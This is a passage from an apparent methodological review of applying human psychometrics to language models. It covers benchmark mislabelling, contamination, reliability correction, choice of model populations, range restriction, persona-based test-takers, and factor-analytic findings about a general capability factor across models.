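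These labels affect the conclusions. Across 591 models, HellaSwag, labeled a test of fluid reasoning, correlated 0.95 with Winogrande, labeled a test of reading, but only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two fluid reasoning tests. Anyone who trusts the labels would conclude that fluid reasoning is not a single ability in models, separate from reading. If HellaSwag and Winogrande both measure common sense, however, these correlations are no evidence against fluid reasoning. A researcher looking for the human relation between reasoning and reading could also mistake the 0.95 for strong confirmation, when both tests might only be measuring the same ability.

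The other nine tests in the battery come from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) use the answers of 1,000 models to argue that MMLU measures recall of facts more than reasoning, and that its science and mathematics questions require a separate ability from the rest. Their evidence for separate abilities is thin, because the estimated correlation between the two was 0.965, which means they share about 93% of their variance. The division also doesn't separate recall from reasoning well, as Paquin and Jain partly acknowledge, because it groups college biology with science and mathematics but formal logic with the other subjects.

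Benchmarks often seem to be mislabelled. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates how much of each ability benchmark items demand. The items in many benchmarks varied little in how much of the intended ability they demanded, and some benchmarks had items that varied widely in their demands on other abilities.

### Context length as a measure of short-term memory

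None of the 12 tests measures short-term memory. Ilić and Gignac mention context length, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once, as a possible rough proxy. Like short-term memory, context length limits how much recent information is available, but it is a specification and doesn't measure how well a model uses that information.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this with a task from research on human memory. A model reads a list in which 46 categories, such as tools and landforms, repeatedly receive new values. The current tool might be a plunger, then a ruler, then a hammer. The model must then give the latest value for each category. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell steadily, and models typically erred by giving an outdated value. Accuracy also fell when the total text length stayed the same, so length alone was not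 the cause. Models with more parameters did better, but the size of the context window made no significant difference.

Wang and Sun tested models available by mid-2025, and newer ones may score higher. But their result shows that two models can have the same context length and differ greatly in how well they keep track of what they have read. Finding no correlation between context length and reasoning would therefore be weak evidence that working memory is unrelated to reasoning in models. A positive correlation would also be hard to interpret, because newer models tend to have both longer contexts and better reasoning.

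### Contamination, format and other testing conditions

A test label that is right for people can be wrong for models because of their training data. As Freiesleben points out, that data may include the items of established human tests, such as the Wechsler scales, in which case the test may measure memory for the answers. Such contamination can turn almost any reasoning test into a knowledge test. A new test can have the same problem if its items are famous. For example, a child may have to work out the pattern in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, but this is the Fibonacci sequence, which probably appears many times in a model's training data.

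Contamination can raise the correlations between tests if the same models have seen the answers to several of them, because those models' scores rise together. It can also lower the correlations if different models have seen different tests. Researchers can look for contamination by changing the names and numbers in a problem without changing how it is solved. Kearns cites studies in which such changes shifted scores drastically. But a drop might also mean that the model is sensitive to wording, so it helps to make the same kinds of changes to newly written items, which no model can have memorised.

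Answer format alone can make scores correlate. Paquin and Jain measured how steeply each model's accuracy on MMLU's science and mathematics questions fell as the questions required longer chains of reasoning. Accuracy seemed to fall more steeply for better models, with a correlation of −0.77 between ability and slope. But weak models were already near 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, so their accuracy had little room to fall. When Paquin and Jain simulated models that guessed but had no real differences in steepness, the correlation was −0.90. Only a small effect remained after they accounted for guessing. Scores on multiple-choice tests may also correlate because some models are better at eliminating bad options. Measuring each ability in at least two formats helps show whether a correlation comes from the format.

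The method of obtaining an answer also matters. Researchers can calculate which option the model assigns the highest probability, or they can have the model write the option's number. Chizhov and colleagues tried both with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. When they removed the question text from HellaSwag items, the model made the same choice as before on 74% of items by the first method but on only 50% by the second.

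Researchers also have to choose the wording of the instructions, which can affect scores. The usual measure of reliability won't detect this, because it compares a model's answers across items. If a phrasing lowers the model's score on every item, the answers are still consistent across items. Running each test with several phrasings shows how much the wording affects scores, and averaging the scores reduces the effect.

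Tools raise a similar problem. A model that can run code may solve a GSM8K problem by writing a short program, and one that can take notes may pass a memory test by consulting them. The score then reflects the model and its tools together. The rules on tools should therefore be the same for every model and match what the construct is supposed to include. A test of mental arithmetic, for example, usually doesn't allow a calculator.

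### Reliability and the number of items

Measurement error lowers correlations even when a test has the right label. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between test-takers. The rest is random error, which is unrelated to anything else. The expected correlation between two tests is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

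If two abilities have a true correlation of 0.8 and their tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or 0.52. A researcher who ignored this might report that a strong human relation is only moderate in models. Dividing the observed correlation by √(0.7 × 0.6) gives an estimate of the true one.

The table applies this correction to some of Ilić and Gignac's results. Their elementary mathematics test has only 51 items and a reliability of 0.74, so its weak correlation with HellaSwag might be due to measurement error alone.

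| Tests | Labels | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag and elementary mathematics | both fluid reasoning | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| HellaSwag and GSM8K | both fluid reasoning | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| GSM8K and elementary mathematics | both fluid reasoning | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| HellaSwag and Winogrande | fluid reasoning; reading and writing | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| GSM8K and mathematical knowledge | fluid reasoning; quantitative knowledge | 0.80 | 0.83 |
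| Elementary mathematics and mathematical knowledge | fluid reasoning; quantitative knowledge | 0.73 | 0.88 |

Measurement error explains little of HellaSwag's poor fit with the other reasoning tests. After correction for this error, the two mathematical tests of "fluid reasoning" still correlate more strongly with a test of mathematical knowledge than with each other, which is another reason to doubt their labels.

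The correction also matters for comparisons with people. Ilić and Gignac put the reliability of human subtests at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice, against a median of 0.97 for their model tests. The correction raises the typical human correlation from 0.45–0.50 to roughly 0.6, but raises their average for models only from 0.73 to about 0.75. The gap therefore narrows from about 0.25 to about 0.15.

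Longer tests are more reliable, because errors on individual items tend to cancel out. If new items are as good as the old ones, multiplying a test's length by *k* changes its reliability from *r* to *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). By this formula, the elementary mathematics test would need about 160 items to reach 0.90. Fewer items can be enough if they are well chosen. *Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) reports versions of HellaSwag, Winogrande and GSM8K with about 60 questions each and reliabilities of 0.96 to 0.99.

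However, the short versions correlated only about 0.90 with the full ones, although reliabilities that high would allow a correlation close to 1. Choosing items for reliability may therefore have slightly changed what the tests measure. Reliability also depends on which models take the test. The 591 models ranged from very weak to strong, and a test that separates them easily may be much less reliable among a few leading models with similar scores. Researchers should therefore re-estimate reliability for the models they study, especially before treating a low correlation as evidence that two abilities are distinct.

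## Choosing the examinees: which models to count, and as how many

Correlations depend on the choice of models at least as much as reliability does, and a different choice can reverse their sign. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) correlated scores on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The correlation was 0.50 across all 4,576 models on a public leaderboard, but −0.64 across a curated subset of 188. Both figures are correct, because they describe different sets of models.

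The examinee population is the set of test-takers across which a researcher computes correlations. In human studies, each person counts as one test-taker. It is less clear what should count as one model, because a developer can download a model, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name, and a leaderboard will then list the two separately.

### Six possible populations

Most published models begin as a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to follow instructions. Models that share a base model, a developer's training recipe or much of their training data form a model family. Developers can also change how a finished model runs by giving it tools or varying its thinking budget, the amount of text it may write working on a problem before it answers.

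| Test-takers | What their correlations can answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Independently trained base models | Do abilities go together across separate training runs? | Few exist, and they share much of their training text |
| All public fine-tunes | Does one score predict another among models that people can download? | Many entries descend from a few base models |
| Frontier systems, the most capable models of the day | Do the best models have the same strengths? | Few models with similar scores, and little public information about their training |
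| Different sizes within one family | Do abilities grow together as a model gets larger? | The answer may hold only for that family |
| One model under many prompts or personas | Do instructions that change one score also change another? | All the test-takers have the same parameters |
| Models with tools or varied thinking budgets | Do extra resources raise several scores together? | Scores reflect the resources as well as the model |

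Independently trained base models are the closest counterpart to the people in a human study, because each has its own history. They suit studies of whether abilities go together in language models generally. By contrast, a company choosing a model from a public list, with only a reasoning score to go on, needs to know how abilities correlate across the models on that list, even if most of them are related.

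Varying the size, prompt or thinking budget of one model is closer to an experiment than to a survey, since the researcher changes one thing and holds most others constant. Adding the results to a survey of different models can distort it. A model tested at five thinking budgets counts five times, although its five sets of scores are probably much more alike than those of five unrelated models.

### Whether different names make models independent

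Ilić and Gignac had to decide what counts as one model when they collected scores in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site listed 3,862 models, many of them nearly identical. Ilić and Gignac place models on a continuum of uniqueness, from new architectures trained from scratch, through fine-tuned and merged models, to clones. They note that no universally accepted rule exists for where to draw the line, and they drew it in three places:

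- First, they used a clustering algorithm, tuned by trial on groups of slight variants, to remove redundant models. This left 2,680. Another 264 had disappeared from the site three months later, and two names differed only in their capital letters, so the first sample had 2,415 models.
- For the second sample, they judged the uniqueness of those 2,415 from their names and parameter counts. They excluded 816, which left 1,599.
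- For the third, they went back to the 2,415 and applied an automatic rule. It treated two models as too similar if they had the same number of parameters and 20 or fewer single-character edits would turn one name into the other. This left 591.

The three samples gave very similar results, and Ilić and Gignac based their main analysis on the sample of 591. This agreement suggests that the exact cut-off made little difference. It is much weaker evidence that shared ancestry made little difference, because all three samples come from the same list and could contain the same model families in similar proportions.

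Different names are weak evidence of different origins. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) lists NeuralHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B and MedChat3.5 among the descendants of Mistral 7B, a base model from the French company Mistral. Turning one of these names into the other takes more than 20 edits, so the automatic rule would keep both. The rule would also treat two separately trained models as near-copies if their parameter counts matched and their names had no more than 20 characters, because any two names that short are within 20 edits of each other. The median model in the smallest sample had 7.24 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of Mistral 7B. This suggests, but does not prove, that many of the 591 models were its descendants.

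Parameters are better evidence of ancestry than names. Training starts from random parameters, and a network's internal units have no natural order, so units in the same position are not expected to resemble each other in two models trained from separate random starts. Fine-tuning, however, tends to leave units where they were. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this to compare 21 models with the same architecture and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. They traced layers of Llama 3.2-3B to Llama 3.1-8B using a second test that also works across architectures. The two models differ in parameter count, so the automatic rule would have counted them separately.

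These tests need access to the parameters, which developers of closed models don't provide. They also define independence narrowly. Two models count as independent if they started from different random parameters, even if they trained on exactly the same text or one learned from the other's answers.

### Measuring relatedness from what models write

Yax and colleagues measure relatedness from outputs alone, with a method borrowed from population genetics. They give each model 128 short openings from mathematical or programming texts and have it continue each opening 32 times. They then compare the first four characters of the continuations. In the genetic analogy, an opening is a gene and a continuation is one of the variants of that gene. The similarity of two models is:

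similarity = Σ *p*₁*p*₂ / √(Σ *p*₁² × Σ *p*₂²)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the first and second model's attempts that produced a particular continuation, and the sums run over all continuations of all openings. Suppose there is only one opening. The first model continues it with "like" 80% of the time and "prefer" 20%, and the second writes "like" 60% of the time and "prefer" 40%. Their similarity is (0.48 + 0.08) / √(0.68 × 0.52), or 0.94. A third model that writes "like" 10% of the time and "hate" 90% has a similarity of 0.11 to the first. The genetic distance between two models is the negative logarithm of their similarity.

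The method recovered the known family tree of five Mistral descendants and sorted most of 111 open and 45 closed models into their families. It also placed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models close together, though they came from different developers. Each had trained on its own version of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. Models trained separately can therefore turn out similar if they train on similar text.

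Relatedness measured in this way predicts benchmark scores. Yax and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict a language model's scores on six benchmarks from its similarity to other models, then tested it on a family left out of the training data. Predicted and true scores correlated 0.68 on average, so similarity accounted for nearly half of the variation in scores. Within individual families, the correlation averaged 0.64.

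If models with similar outputs also have similar scores, a second such model adds less information than an unrelated one would. But output similarity probably reflects ability as well as ancestry. The openings came from mathematics and code, where some continuations are correct and others aren't, so two unrelated models may agree because both are good at mathematics. Dropping every model that is close to another on this measure might therefore exclude unrelated models that are merely equally able. It is safer to define families by documented base models and use output similarity to find undocumented relatives.

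### How many independent models a sample is worth

Relatedness among models makes a correlation look more certain than it is. The intraclass correlation measures how alike the members of a family are on a test. It is the share of the variance in scores that lies between families, and equals the correlation between two randomly chosen members of the same family.

Suppose that a sample contains 600 models, in 20 families of 30, and that the intraclass correlation is 0.8. The effective sample size is the number of unrelated models that would give an equally precise average score:

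effective size = number of models / (1 + (family size − 1) × intraclass correlation)

This gives an effective size of 600 / (1 + 29 × 0.8) = 600 / 24.2, or about 25. The loss is slightly smaller for the correlation between two tests. If both have an intraclass correlation of 0.8 and are otherwise unrelated, the formula uses the product, 0.64, and the effective size is about 31.

The number of unrelated models affects how precisely a correlation can be estimated. If two tests correlate 0.50 across 600 unrelated models, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.56. With 25 unrelated models, it runs from 0.13 to 0.75, so the true correlation could be weak or strong.

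Adding more models from the same families barely increases the effective sample size. Five models from each of the 20 families make a sample of 100 with an effective size of 24. Including the other 500 models raises the effective size by about one. It can't exceed 20 / 0.8, or 25, however many models each family has, so the only way to learn much more is to find more families.

The figure of 0.8 is invented, and the real one has to be estimated separately for each score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) show how much the choice of score matters for a related quantity, the degree to which sibling models' scores would rise and fall together if someone redrew the test items. They tested five fine-tunes of one small base model on MMLU (14,042 questions) and GSM8K (1,319 questions). Across all the questions together, the siblings' correlation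 was 0.90, because they mostly got the same ones right. For the average of the two benchmark scores, it was only 0.46. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the chance variation in that average because it has fewer questions, and the siblings were much less alike on it. The average's correlation also depended on how the items were redrawn, and rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen redrew whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions.

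Correlations estimated from few models are imprecise even when the models are unrelated to each other. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) repeats Perlitz and colleagues' advice to compare benchmarks on at least ten models, because correlations from smaller sets depend heavily on which models are included. The paper used 15, which gives a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. That is enough to distinguish a strong correlation from none, but not a correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.6.

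Missing scores further reduce the number of usable models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) retained 421 of 548 model configurations, but three of its benchmarks had scores for only 112 to 121 models. A correlation between two benchmarks can use only models with scores on both, so different entries in one correlation table describe different populations of models. If only the strongest models have scores on the newest benchmark, its correlations come from a much narrower range of ability than the others.

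### How pooling and selection change a correlation

Combining different kinds of models can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose a sample has equal numbers of small and large models, and two tests are uncorrelated within each group. Each test has a standard deviation of 1 within each group, but the large models score 4 points higher on average on both tests. The correlation between the tests across the whole sample is then 0.8.

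Every model is then 2 points above or below the overall average because of its group, which adds 2² = 4 to the variance of each test. It adds the same amount to the covariance, because the group that is ahead on one test is also ahead on the other. The correlation in the combined sample is:

4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8

If the groups differ by only 2 points, the same steps give 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. In the same way, vocabulary correlates strongly with shoe size in a sample of five-year-olds and adults.

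The pooled correlation is real, and useful to someone who doesn't know which group a model belongs to, but it doesn't show that the two abilities go together among models of the same size. Sha and Zhao attribute the change of sign between MATH and MuSR to model size. Larger models tend to do better on both, so a sample with a wide range of sizes gives a positive correlation however the two are related at any one size. Adjusting for size is a separate step, done after choosing the sample.

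Selecting models has the opposite effect, since it usually weakens correlations. Suppose that two tests correlate 0.8 across all models, and that each has a variance of 1. The first test predicts 64% of the variance in the second, and the other 36% is unrelated to it. A researcher then keeps only the top models on the first test, so that its standard deviation falls to 30% of what it was. Keeping the top 1% of a bell-shaped distribution would do roughly this. Three things follow:

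- The variance of the first test falls to 0.3² = 0.09.
- The part of the second test's variance that the first one predicts falls to 0.64 × 0.09 = 0.058.
- The unrelated part stays at 0.36, so the correlation is √(0.058 / 0.418), or about 0.37.

A correlation between test scores can shrink when the sample covers only a narrow range of ability, even though the models themselves haven't changed. Statisticians call this range restriction, and it is a serious problem for studies of frontier systems, which all score near the top on many tests. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), for example, reports that among models in a narrow band of ability, accuracy on one benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.21 with estimated capability.

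Selecting on an average score can distort the correlation more. Leaderboards usually rank models by their average across tests, and a model with a middling score on one test can only reach the top if it does very well on another. In the same example, if the researcher keeps only the models with the highest average on the two tests, and the standard deviation of that average falls to 30% of its original value, the correlation drops from 0.8 to about −0.10. Someone who studied only the top of a leaderboard might conclude that models trade one ability off against the other, when selection alone had produced the negative correlation.

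Some correlations change little when the set of models changes. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of 0.96 between BBH and MMLU-Pro, two broad benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, and it stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subsets of models. Checking several plausible sets shows which correlations depend on the choice of models.

Psychologists can often correct for range restriction in people. If a study tested only university students, they can estimate the correlation for all adults using the spread of scores in a national sample. Models have no equivalent sample, so there is no right spread to correct to. Anyone can widen the spread by adding very small models or narrow it by leaving them out. The average correlation of 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac found therefore depends partly on which models people had uploaded by March 2024. The human average is 0.45 to 0.50, but nobody has matched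 the spread of ability in the two groups, so the difference between the averages may partly reflect a difference in spread.

### Why correlations across models don't describe any one model

Even when a population is well chosen, findings about the group may not describe its individual members. The psychologists Peter Molenaar and Denny Borsboom have both argued that the structure of differences between people need not match the structure of any single person's mind. For example, faster typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slower ones because they are more skilled, but a person who types faster than usual makes more mistakes.

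Similarly, suppose that arithmetic and vocabulary scores correlate 0.7 across base models because some developers trained on more text, which raised both. Inside each model, the two abilities could still depend on different circuits, and training one model further on arithmetic might leave its vocabulary unchanged or even harm it. Conversely, a circuit that two tasks share won't make their scores correlate if it works equally well in every model, just as colour vision won't make scores on two colour-based tasks correlate among people who all see colour equally well.

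Molenaar's argument uses a mathematical result about when averages over a group match averages over time for one member. Roughly, every member must follow the same statistical process, and that process must not change with time. People don't meet these conditions because they differ from one another and they develop. Models don't either, because they differ in architecture and training data, and their abilities change throughout training.

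A correlation "within" one model has no obvious definition. A researcher could compute it across stages of training, where it would probably be high because most scores rise together, or across different wordings of the instructions, where the same two scores might be unrelated. Neither result has to agree with the correlation across models.

A model's score on a general factor found across models gives its position relative to other models, so we shouldn't expect to find the factor as a component inside a particular network. If only one language model existed, it could still reason and remember, but it would have no position on a general factor.

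### Personas as test-takers

One model can also supply hundreds of test-takers if a researcher instructs it to answer as a different person each time. These personas are easy to create, and their scores often correlate in ways that resemble human results. But the model was trained on a great deal of text about people, so the correlations may reflect that text rather than the structure of the model's own abilities.

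Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used the answers of 272 Taiwanese university students to seven questionnaires on personality, mood, empathy, loneliness and similar traits. The questionnaires yielded 16 scores per student. They put one student's answers to one questionnaire into the prompt and instructed a model to answer the other six as that student would. They repeated this for every student and every questionnaire with 14 variants of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

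Larger variants reproduced the pattern of human correlations more closely, but they also exaggerated it. Hsu and colleagues measured this with a slope, which is 1 when the differences between correlations are as large in a model's answers as in people's. In the nine variants they examined most closely, the slope ranged from 0.52 in the smallest to 1.53 in the largest. Measurement error in the human questionnaires explains part of the exaggeration, but after correction for it, the slopes of the tested models with seven billion parameters or more were still 1.19 to 1.39.

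These results show that the models have learned which traits go together in people. A model that reads a lonely student's answers can infer that the student is probably less satisfied with life, and answer accordingly. The two traits then correlate across the 272 personas, even if the model itself is neither lonely nor dissatisfied. A novelist who understood people could produce the same correlations by inventing 272 believable characters. The exaggeration fits this explanation, because someone working from general knowledge of people tends to make characters more typical than real individuals are.

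For each of the 16 scores, Hsu and colleagues also compared a model's internal activity when the prompt described a person with high answers and when it described one with low answers. They then checked whether scores that correlate in people had similar patterns of activity. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to follow instructions, the match with the human correlations was 0.66. In all seven base models it was 0.14 or less. But the base version of that Qwen model still exaggerated the human correlations, with a slope of 1.28, so a model can produce them without this internal pattern. Where the pattern exists, it may be how the model stores its knowledge of people, though Hsu and colleagues note that they haven't shown that it produces the answers.

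Those questionnaires measure traits, and playing a person with lower ability is harder for a model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, report that simulated students are normally too accurate and too similar to one another. They cite a study in which OpenAI's o1 scored 99% whatever persona it was given. To correct this, they wrote into each prompt which of five skills in subtracting fractions the student had mastered. In the best case, this raised the rank correlation between the simulated and real difficulty of 15 test items from 0.24 to as much as 0.90.

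Simulated students with assigned skills are useful for estimating item difficulty, which was Zhou and colleagues' aim. They would not show how abilities relate in models, because correlations between their skills would mostly reflect how the researchers assigned those skills. In one condition, Zhou and colleagues gave each simulated student an independent 50% chance of having each skill, so the assigned skills were unrelated. In another, they drew the combinations of skills from an analysis of 536 real students, which built the human relations into the sample.

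Whether persona results count as evidence about a construct depends partly on what "construct" means for a model. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, use the word for systematic patterns of response, without claiming an underlying psychological state. By that definition, Hsu and colleagues found human-like relations between constructs. The definition works reasonably well for traits that a chatbot displays to its users, but badly for abilities. If a model plays someone with a poor memory and also starts to reason badly, this doesn't show that its own reasoning depends on its own memory. A better test would actually impair the model's memory, for example by hiding earlier parts of the text, and see whether its reasoning suffered.

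### Rules for setting up the sample

**Researchers should define the population of models before computing any correlations.** They should specify which models are eligible, what counts as one test-taker, and which prompts, tools and thinking budgets apply. If they decide this afterwards, they can choose among several correlations, which may differ even in sign, as the MATH and MuSR example shows. Variants of one model, including the same model at different thinking budgets, should count as one family.

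**Studies should report correlations both within and between model families.** The between-family correlation is the correlation between the families' average scores on the two tests. The within-family correlation uses each model's scores after subtracting its family's average on each test. In the earlier pooling example, reporting both would have exposed the problem, because the within-group correlation was zero. This method needs a good number of families. With only two, the between-family correlation is always 1 or −1 if their averages differ on both tests, since two points lie on a straight line. A correlation that appears only between families points to something that differs between them, such as training text. One that appears within a family whose models differ in size may be due to size alone.

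**Uncertainty should be estimated by resampling families, not individual models.** The usual method, the bootstrap, draws a new sample at random from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the correlation varies. If the original sample has 20 families, each new sample should consist of 20 randomly drawn families with all their members. Drawing individual models would treat members of the same family as independent and make the confidence interval too narrow. A simpler alternative is to keep one random model per family and repeat the analysis with different picks. With 20 families and an intraclass correlation of 0.8, this loses little precision, because 20 unrelated models provide nearly as much information as the original 600.

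Resampling can't make up for having too few families. Across their 14 variants, Hsu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between the strength of the internal pattern and the degree of exaggeration. Resampling the variants gave an interval from 0.19 to 0.87. They warn that even this wide interval doesn't establish that the result holds in unrelated families, because all 14 variants came from two families. Resampling the families instead would produce only three different samples: the first family twice, the second twice, or one of each.

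## Finding the factors: what correlations across models show

Researchers arrange the models' test scores in a matrix with one row per model and one column per test, then apply factor analysis to the correlations between the columns. They must choose how many factors to extract and how to describe them, and depending on these choices, they can find one general ability or several separate ones in the same scores.

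Analysts either drop rows and columns with missing scores or estimate those scores from the others. Huang and Gu (2026) prove in *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* that a factor model can give accurate estimates even when many answers are missing, but they assume that every answer is equally likely to be missing. A leaderboard violates this assumption if developers mainly report the tests on which their models do well.

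### Deciding how many factors there are

Suppose a battery has two reasoning tests and two knowledge tests. Across models, tests of the same kind correlate 0.7 and tests of different kinds correlate 0.5 (invented figures). If we standardize each test to a variance of 1, the total variance to explain is 4.

The first principal component weights all four tests equally and has a variance of 2.7, or 67.5% of the total. The second has a variance of 0.7 and weights the reasoning tests positively and the knowledge tests negatively. The remaining two each have a variance of 0.3.

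Researchers sometimes present the positive weights on a first component as a sign of general ability, but positive correlations guarantee them. The variance of a weighted sum of scores is:

variance = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ

Here wᵢ is the weight of test *i*, and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tests *i* and *j*. If every correlation is positive and the weights have mixed signs, switching the negative weights to positive increases the component's variance. The component with the most variance must therefore have weights of one sign, so its positive weights add no evidence beyond the correlations.

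The average correlation also sets a minimum for the share of the variance that the first component explains. With *k* tests and an average correlation of *r*, that minimum is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*, because an equally weighted sum of the tests already explains that much.

Parallel analysis is a common way to decide how many factors to keep. The analyst generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, calculates their components, and keeps only the real components that have more variance than the random ones. In a large random sample of four unrelated tests, every component has a variance close to 1. The analyst would therefore drop the example's second component, at 0.7, even though the correlations clearly form two groups. Parallel analysis can miss a second factor when it is closely related to the first, so a one-factor result doesn't rule out narrower abilities. Ilić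 and Gignac cite evidence that the procedure gets the number of factors wrong in about a quarter of cases.

Alternatively, researchers can use the Hull method to choose the number of factors beyond which adding another doesn't improve the fit enough to justify the added complexity. They can also fit factor models with different numbers of factors and compare how well they reproduce the correlations.

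### Different descriptions of the same correlations

With two or more factors, the correlations don't determine a single set of loadings, because analysts can rotate the factors (replace them with mixtures of themselves) without changing any predicted correlation. They usually choose a rotation that gives each test a high loading on one factor and low loadings on the rest. Each description in the table reproduces the correlations of 0.7 and 0.5, apart from rounding.

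| Description | Loadings of the reasoning tests | Loadings of the knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors, unrotated | 0.77 on A, 0.32 on B | 0.77 on A, −0.32 on B |
| Two factors, rotated but uncorrelated | 0.77 on A, 0.32 on B | 0.32 on A, 0.77 on B |
| Two factors that correlate 0.71 | 0.84 on A | 0.84 on B |
| Bifactor: a general factor and two narrower ones | 0.71 on general, 0.45 on reasoning | 0.71 on general, 0.45 on knowledge |

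Two studies could describe the same data in ways that seem contradictory. One using the third description would report two abilities, reasoning and knowledge, while one using the bifactor description would report a general ability that explains half the variance and narrower factors that explain only 20%.

In a correlated-factor model, "reasoning" means everything the reasoning tests share, but in a bifactor model it means only what they share beyond the general factor. A bifactor study that finds no reasoning factor therefore doesn't show that the language models it tested can't reason, or that they don't differ in reasoning.

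A one-factor model can't reproduce these correlations, because it would predict about 0.57 for every pair. Analysts measure such failures with fit indices. CFI and TLI compare a model with one in which all tests are unrelated, while RMSEA and SRMR measure misfit. Ilić and Gignac treat CFI and TLI values of at least 0.95 as acceptable, and RMSEA and SRMR values up to 0.08. Adding factors can make a model fit chance patterns in the sample, so checking how well it predicts answers that the analyst held back is also useful.

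### Three factors in 2023, nearly one in 2024

The two early studies have mostly historical value now, but they show how far such choices affect the result. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models of the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The average correlation was 0.56. The Hull method suggested three factors, which Burnell and colleagues rotated and allowed to correlate:

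- Comprehension, with high loadings for summarising news articles and answering questions about a passage.
- Language modelling, which is success at predicting the next piece of text.
- Reasoning, with high loadings for mathematics problems and abstract patterns.

Together the three factors explained 82% of the variance, but the factor model fitted badly, with a CFI of 0.70 and an RMSEA of 0.26. Burnell and colleagues expected poor fit with so few language models. They checked the result using a Bayesian method better suited to small samples and again found three factors, with similar loadings.

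However, both analyses used the same 29 models, and a few of these had extreme scores. On the reasoning factor, two closely related versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1, while the next model scored 1.0 and most scored below zero. Judging by the published factor scores, these two versions account for 78% of the variance in reasoning, and one small version of InstructGPT accounts for 56% of the variance in language modelling. The reasoning factor may therefore largely describe how two related models differ from the rest, and a second analysis of the same scores can't rule this out.

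Ilić and Gignac first fitted a human-style hierarchy to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, with a general factor above fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. The hierarchy failed because it produced negative variances for two of the four abilities. A variance can't be negative, so this result suggests that the proposed structure was wrong.

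They then explored the data without fixing the factor structure in advance. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model had a TLI of only 0.81. A two-factor model raised the TLI to 0.87, still below their threshold, and gave HellaSwag an implausible loading of 1.07. The two factors were strongly correlated (0.78).

The final model was a bifactor model with a general factor for all 12 tests and a narrower factor for knowledge and reading. It also allowed extra correlations within three pairs of very similar tests, such as European and US history. Its CFI was 0.98 and its SRMR was 0.025, but its RMSEA of 0.089 was slightly above the usual limit. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, and its loadings ranged from 0.64 to 0.96, with an average of 0.81. Loadings on the knowledge and reading factor averaged 0.50.

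This good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Ilić and Gignac designed their statistical model after seeing which simpler ones failed, and added one of the extra correlations based on the fitted model. They then tested the result on the same language models. A fair test would need new ones.

They also compared the factors with parameter count for 577 models. The general factor correlated 0.54 with size, so size explained about 29% of its variance. Scores rose steeply up to about ten billion parameters and more slowly after that. The knowledge and reading factor correlated only 0.11 with size, partly because it stopped rising at 15 to 20 billion parameters.

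Rotation explains part of the disagreement between the studies. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the average correlation across 27 tasks was 0.56, which means that the first component explains at least 58% of the variance. The data therefore contained a large general dimension, but rotation divided it among the three factors. But those factors correlated only 0.22 to 0.51 with each other, far below the 0.78 that Ilić and Gignac found, so the data differed as well.

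The choice of tests probably explains much of that difference. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from MMLU and shared its multiple-choice format. Burnell and colleagues used a more varied set that included text prediction, which models can get worse at when they are trained to follow instructions. This training correlated −0.50 with language modelling but 0.44 with reasoning, a contrast that could not have appeared without text prediction tests.

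### What newer studies add

Newer models still yield a large general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, which explained 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same thing. They don't report fitting a second factor, and parallel analysis alone could have missed one.

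Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers models up to GPT-5, reports a smaller second dimension. The first component explained about half the variance, and its weights were all positive, as they must be if the benchmarks correlate positively. The second was of borderline significance in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights for agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions such as operating a computer, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

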